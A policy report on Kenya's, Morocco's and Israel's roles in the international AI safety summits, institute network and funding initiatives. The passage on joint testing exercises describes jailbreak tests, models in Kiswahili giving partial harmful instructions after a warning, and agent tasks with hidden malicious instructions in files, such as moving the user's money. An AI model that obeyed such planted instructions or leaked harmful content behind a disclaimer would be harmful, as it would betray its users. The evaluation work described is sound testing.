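### Kenya in the network of AI safety institutes

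The San Francisco meeting launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Kenya was the only member that had not taken part in the leaders' session in Seoul, and the others are all rich economies.

Thigo called Kenya "a founding member of this global initiative to advance AI safety science", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. In a plenary session, he said shared approaches to safety should make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations", the Kenya News Agency reported. Like Tijani, he linked safety to access, but Kenya's government had also signed up for technical work.

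Kenya took part in a test of how well AI models' safeguards work in different languages. The network dates the exercise to February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the participants tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The tests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. A third model judged the answers, and people fluent in each language checked its judgements.

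Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. In Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions anyway, which an automatic judge could easily mistake for a refusal. They also produced more invented or meaningless text than in languages with more training data.

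The participants tested most languages only once, with few human reviewers, and both models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current systems. They are more useful as evidence that a safety test in English cannot replace one in Kiswahili, the concern behind the Seoul ministers' clause on linguistic diversity.

Kenya contributed more directly to the next exercise, on AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools to go with them. The other tasks came from existing public datasets. The exercise also had 79 tasks on leaks of sensitive information.

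The testers gave each task to two models in nine languages, again including Kiswahili. If a user directly asked for help with a crime, the model passed only by refusing. Other tasks were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass these, the model had to ignore the hidden instruction without refusing the whole task. The tools only imitated real actions, so nobody could lose real money, but the test was also less realistic. The main aim was to improve testing methods, so the exercise is better evidence of Kenya's technical contribution than of how safe the models were.

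After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government. The new name omits the word "safety", but the network still works on the subject, as the tests on fraud and data leaks show. The members have since published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated testing, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) confirmed that Kenya was still a member in 2026.

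Kenya has fewer means to act on the test results. It has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019, and most of its AI research money comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026). It is also seeking help from frontier developers. In July 2026 Thigo met Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as part of a push to use frontier AI in public services, according to *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* (Lusige, 2026). These contacts could give Kenya better access to the models it wants to test, but could also make it more reluctant to criticise the companies.

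### The AI for Development partnership

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the UK announced an £80 million ($100 million) partnership on AI for development, starting in sub-Saharan Africa. The UK government promised £38 million of this. The other funders were Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and unnamed partners in Africa. The announcement does not break down their shares. Google and Microsoft welcomed the partnership without stating a contribution.

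Over five years, the money was to pay for postgraduate training, fellowships, computing power and AI models built with African data. The work in Nigeria focused on research skills and local datasets, while the work in Kenya focused on helping innovators expand their projects.

The UK set several measurable goals for its part of the work:

- bring the benefits of AI to the 700 million people who speak 46 African languages
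- create or expand at least eight responsible AI research labs at African universities
- help at least ten countries write sound rules for AI
- make at least five African countries influential in the global debate on AI

The goal on rules is closest to the summit's subject, and the announcement also mentions helping African governments reduce risks, but most of the money was for skills, data and innovation. The partnership is the clearest financial result of Bletchley for African countries, though it had little to do with testing frontier models.

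Progress is difficult to judge because the funders do not seem to have published a combined account of what they have spent or how many labs and countries they have helped, and the five years run until late 2028. Some of them have funded similar work separately. In 2026 the LINGUA Africa programme selected 26 projects covering more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages, according to Microsoft, which funds it with Google and the Gates Foundation. Microsoft does not present the programme as part of AI for Development, so it can't count as a result of the Bletchley promise.

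The Gates Foundation has since announced its own plan to spend at least $1 billion over two years on wider access to AI, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). This is ten times as much as the whole Bletchley partnership, though it is not only for Africa.

### Current AI

Current AI, which makes grants for AI projects in the public interest, began in Paris with $400 million in commitments and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Its founder and board chair, Martin Tisné, was also France's envoy for public-interest AI at the summit. He argued that the main obstacle to such projects was a shortage of data rather than computing power (Kahn, 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). Governments hold useful data that the public cannot easily use, and could create more data if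 they protected people's privacy.

The foundation also planned to support small models for specific tasks, open-source software and the auditing of AI systems. Auditing is a form of safety work, but it is meant to make systems transparent and accountable to the public, whereas the Seoul ministers' thresholds dealt with severe risks.

Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists nine country partners: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Another version of Current AI's release mentions ten governments without listing them all, and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* adds India to the nine. The full list in the first release is safer to rely on.

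It is unclear whether Kenya, Morocco or Nigeria has paid Current AI anything. Before the launch, Current AI said its $400 million would come from governments including Nigeria, according to Gulf News' *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership*. The launch release says only that the governments "committed to supporting the partnership". France, which gave €100 million, is the only one also listed as a core partner, alongside Google, Salesforce and several foundations. The three African governments may have offered political support, data or smaller sums.

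The organisation took more than a year to start giving out money. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and was still looking for its first chief executive that July. Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla, later took the job. By mid-2026 commitments had passed $400 million, while the first grants totalled $3.2 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. The grants went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep indigenous communities' data in their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems.

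Neither Lebanon nor Brazil is a founding government, so a country does not need to be a member for its organisations to receive a grant. None of the first recipients work in Nigeria or Morocco, though speakers of those countries' languages might still benefit from the datasets. Asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir replied that "scale is not always the measure". That is a reasonable defence of a dataset for a small language, but it is less convincing for Current AI's larger ambition of a free public alternative to the big companies' AI, because competitive models are expensive to build and run.

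Current AI has also launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations put together in seven weeks.

### Morocco and the other African signatories

Morocco, Senegal, Djibouti, Egypt, Côte d'Ivoire and South Africa each appear on at least one version of the Paris list, but no version names the ministers or officials who represented them. The lists also don't include everyone who came. Equatorial Guinea, for example, had a minister at the AI Africa Village but did not sign.

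Morocco has the clearest record of activity after the summit. Current AI (2025) reported that Morocco agreed to work more closely with it at a national AI conference in Rabat in July 2025. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a start-up fund of 2.5 billion dirhams ($256 million) to help develop AI at home instead of importing it, according to *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups* (Whitehead, 2026). The planned fund is 80 times the size of Current AI's first round of grants.

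## Israel's delegations and its absence from the Paris list

Israel signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but it is on none of the Paris lists. The people who represented it at Bletchley and Seoul remain unidentified, and there is no clear evidence that an Israeli minister or official attended the Paris summit. The Israeli government does not seem to have explained its absence from the Paris Statement.

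### Who went to Bletchley and Seoul?

The Bletchley summit opened on 1 November 2023, less than four weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. Shortly before the opening, officials at the British Foreign Office advised the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, to withdraw the invitation to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. They feared he would bring up the war in Gaza and overshadow the host, Rishi Sunak, according to The New Arab's *UK civil servants want Israel banned from key AI summit at Bletchley*, which cites The Times. Cleverly and the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, rejected the advice, and a Foreign Office source said the answer was "very firmly" that the Israelis were coming. Cleverly rewrote the advice before it went to Downing Street, according to The JC's *Foreign Office officials 'suggested excluding Israel from AI summit'* (2023).

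The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, also listed Netanyahu among the leaders who would attend, but it did so before the summit, so the article doesn't confirm that he went. Israel's inclusion in the declaration shows that somebody represented it, but not who.

The war was keeping other Israeli officials at home. In October, Daria Tsafrir and her colleagues could not travel to a UN forum session on AI and cybersecurity rules because of "the current situation in Israel", according to the transcript of IGF's *Open Forum #81 Cybersecurity regulation in the age of AI* (2023). Israel may therefore have sent a diplomat already based in London to Bletchley, but that is a guess.

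The ministers' session in Seoul was held in person, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so Israel probably sent someone or had someone from its embassy attend. There is no evidence that Gila Gamliel, the innovation minister, went, though she would have been an obvious choice.

### Israeli policy at the time

No remarks by Israeli delegates at the first two summits seem to have been reported, so the best guide to Israel's views is its policy from the same period. In December 2023, the month after Bletchley, the innovation and justice ministries published a policy on AI regulation and ethics. They preferred rules written by each sector's regulator, along with guidance and standards, over a single general law on AI.

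The government as a whole had still not approved the policy's principles when auditors finished their work in March 2024, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The comptroller pointed out that the EU already had a law based on levels of risk, and warned that Israel's lack of regulation created its own risks.

Israel's National Cyber Directorate wanted something closer to an AI safety institute. Its goal was a national laboratory where all developers could test and improve their models before deployment, according to Tel Aviv University's *Standing Still Is Not an Option When It Comes to AI*. The laboratory would work on "AI resilience", which for a cyber agency mainly means protecting systems from attack and manipulation. That is a narrower job than testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It is unclear whether the laboratory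 ever opened.

Officials have continued to favour light rules. In December 2025 Dror Bin of the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency that funds technology companies, said regulation in many places was "actually slowing down AI". He also wanted rules that protect people, according to JNS's *Israel needs to remain in the forefront of the AI race*.

### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits, Israel signed the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Gamliel said the signature "emphasizes our commitment to responsible innovation and human rights values" and made Israel a full partner in setting international policy, according to All Israel News' *Committed to 'responsible innovation and human rights values,' Israel signs global treaty*. The deputy attorney general, Gilad Noam, said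 Israel had to stay involved in international processes despite the war. He wanted to show Israel's allies that it shared their wish "to foster innovation while protecting human rights".

The convention is a treaty, so unlike the summit declarations, it places legal duties on the states that ratify it. One is to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence.

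Signing the convention does not make these duties binding, however. The Times of Israel's *Israel signs global treaty to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported that the treaty was still awaiting ratification when Israel signed it. The Council of Europe's treaty register is the authoritative record of which states have ratified it since.

Both news outlets reported that 57 countries had signed, but that number is doubtful. The Times of Israel's figure includes all 46 members of the Council of Europe, but the same article opens by naming only the US, the UK and "several other" countries alongside Israel. The 57 were probably the states that negotiated the text.

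The convention covers dangers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, while the safety clauses that Israel had accepted in Seoul four months earlier were mainly about weapons and models that escape human control. Israel's signature on both suggests that it had no general objection to international texts on AI, even during the war.

### A parliamentary hearing before Paris

On 15 January 2025, less than four weeks before the Paris summit, a subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, held a hearing on the country's falling position in AI rankings. Officials from the innovation, foreign, economy and defence ministries and the National Security Council took part. According to the Knesset's minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 9 מישיבת ועדת משנה של ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2025), the hearing lasted almost two hours and nobody mentioned the Paris summit.

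The speakers mostly discussed chips. Two days earlier, the outgoing Biden administration had announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips. The closest US allies faced no limit, but Israel was in a middle group of about 150 countries, with a cap of 50,000 chips that it could double through an agreement with the US. The subcommittee's chair, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, complained that Yemen was in the same group and called on the government to get Israel into the top group by the end of 2026. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before the main limits took effect.

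Ziv Katzir, Israel's member of the Expert Advisory Panel, was less alarmed. He said the cap was about eight to ten times what Israel used in a year and would not threaten its research for the next two or three years. He was more concerned about the group of countries the US had placed Israel in.

Katzir also said the US was right to worry that people could use the technology to make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or harm democracy. These concerns resemble those raised at Bletchley and Seoul. Katzir is the Israeli official with the clearest link to the summits' scientific work, but he was explaining American policy, not proposing new safety measures for Israel. Iris Ambor of the foreign ministry said the meeting had not discussed the dangers of AI. She cited attempts to influence public opinion as a problem officials had barely begun to address.

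### Why is Israel missing from the Paris lists?

Many of the countries at the Paris summit did not sign its statement. Israel's absence from the list stands out because it had signed at the two previous summits and seems to have said nothing about not signing this time, whereas the US and the UK openly declined. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported the UK's reasons, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

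Israel may have quietly refused to sign because of the wording. The AI Action Summit statement called for a "global reflection" on AI that would include respect for humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. The Seoul ministers had mentioned human rights law but not humanitarian law, which Israel stood accused of breaking in Gaza by February 2025. However, the passage does not mention military AI and creates no duty, and no Israeli official is known to have objected to it. Israel's absence from the list is unlikely to have been a public protest, since Israel would have wanted other governments to notice one.

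Israel may also have had nobody at the summit with the authority to sign. The comptroller had found that no single body was in charge of Israel's AI policy, and Katzir told the Knesset that he spoke for a programme shared by eight government bodies. Ambor said the foreign ministry dealt with international agreements on AI but was not the technology ministry. With responsibility divided this way, each department could easily have left a summit invitation to another. But Israel had signed the Seoul text and the Council of Europe convention the year before under much the same arrangements, which weakens this explanation. The silence about Paris at the hearing is also weak evidence, because the members had called the meeting to discuss rankings.

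There is more evidence that Israel had a motive to follow the US. Yosef Gedalyahu of the innovation ministry told the Knesset hearing that officials planned to bring up Israel's chip status with the new US administration, which took office three weeks before the summit. Elad Dvir, who works on AI in the Israeli army, said that Israel had signed an international declaration on the responsible military use of AI in late 2024, after getting some clauses changed, and that the Americans were very pleased. He said neither country wanted very restrictive rules on military AI. Israeli officials therefore knew that their position on AI declarations could affect relations with the US.

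But a motive does not prove that Israel chose not to sign, and other close partners of the US signed in Paris. In December 2025, nine countries including Israel attended the first conference of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, according to Israel National News. All of the other eight except the US and the UK had been on the first Paris list: Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Israel could probably have signed without losing its place among America's technology partners, although it could not have been sure of this in February 2025.

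Poor relations with France are another possible reason. In October 2024 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for countries to stop supplying weapons for use in Gaza, and Netanyahu publicly condemned him. This might have led Israel to stay away or send only junior officials, but no known report connects the dispute with the summit.

Israeli start-ups attended a Paris technology fair earlier in the war, according to Globes' *War fails to keep Israeli startups from VivaTech* (2024), but they were private companies, so this is weak evidence about relations between the French and Israeli governments. France probably did not formally exclude Israel from the summit, because that would have attracted attention. Before Bletchley, newspapers had reported even a suggestion of excluding Israel.

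### Pax Silica and the New Delhi summit

The US-led Pax Silica partnership covers the whole AI supply chain, from critical minerals and energy to chips, data centres and logistics, according to JNS's *Israel joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to shape global AI economy* (2025). Israel joined at the partnership's launch in Washington on 12 December 2025. Katz's *Israel joins Pax Silica Initiative* quotes Avi Simhon, the prime minister's economic adviser, calling Israel's participation "a badge of honor" for the country and its technology industry.

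Two months later, Israel sent a delegation from several ministries to the New Delhi summit and endorsed its declaration. The delegation included Ilan Fluss, a former ambassador, and the head of Israel's new AI directorate, according to The Tribune's *Israel showcases AI vision in New Delhi, calls for deeper tech partnership*. Fluss compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and said that "we have to make sure we're going in the right direction".

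In another interview, Fluss said it was critical to make sure that AI was "doing what it should do" and that it benefited the world, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI reshaping the world, Israel seeks deeper ties with India* (2026). This is the closest an Israeli delegate is known to have come to discussing safety at any of the four summits, but the reported remarks were very general, with no mention of testing or any particular danger. He attended mainly to present Israel's work on AI and find partners.

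The directorate gives Israel the central AI body that the comptroller had found missing. It is part of the prime minister's office, and its head is Erez Eskel (Askal in some English-language reports), a reserve brigadier general. On 16 June 2026 the cabinet approved a national AI programme, which Netanyahu said would make Israel "an AI superpower, just as we did with cyber", according to *Israel’s New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. Israel National News reported that Netanyahu gave the programme two main objectives, superpower status and prosperity.

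Israel presented the directorate's strategy at a Pax Silica summit in Washington that month. Jacob Helberg, the US official who hosted the summit, called Israel a leader in AI cybersecurity and specialised chip design, according to JNS's *Israeli delegation to visit White House for upcoming summit on AI*. He wanted the partners to "reduce single points of failure" in their supply chains, so that no other country could use their dependence to pressure them. Unlike the security discussed at Bletchley, this kind protects a country's access to chips and minerals without making the models built with them any safer.

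The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to an independent UN scientific panel on AI, and Lior Rokach, an Israeli computer scientist at Ben-Gurion University, later became a member. Rokach looked forward to working with experts in philosophy, law and physics, according to Wagenheim in *Important for Israeli to be on United Nations panel on artificial intelligence*. The panel's members serve as individual experts, so Rokach does not speak for the Israeli government.
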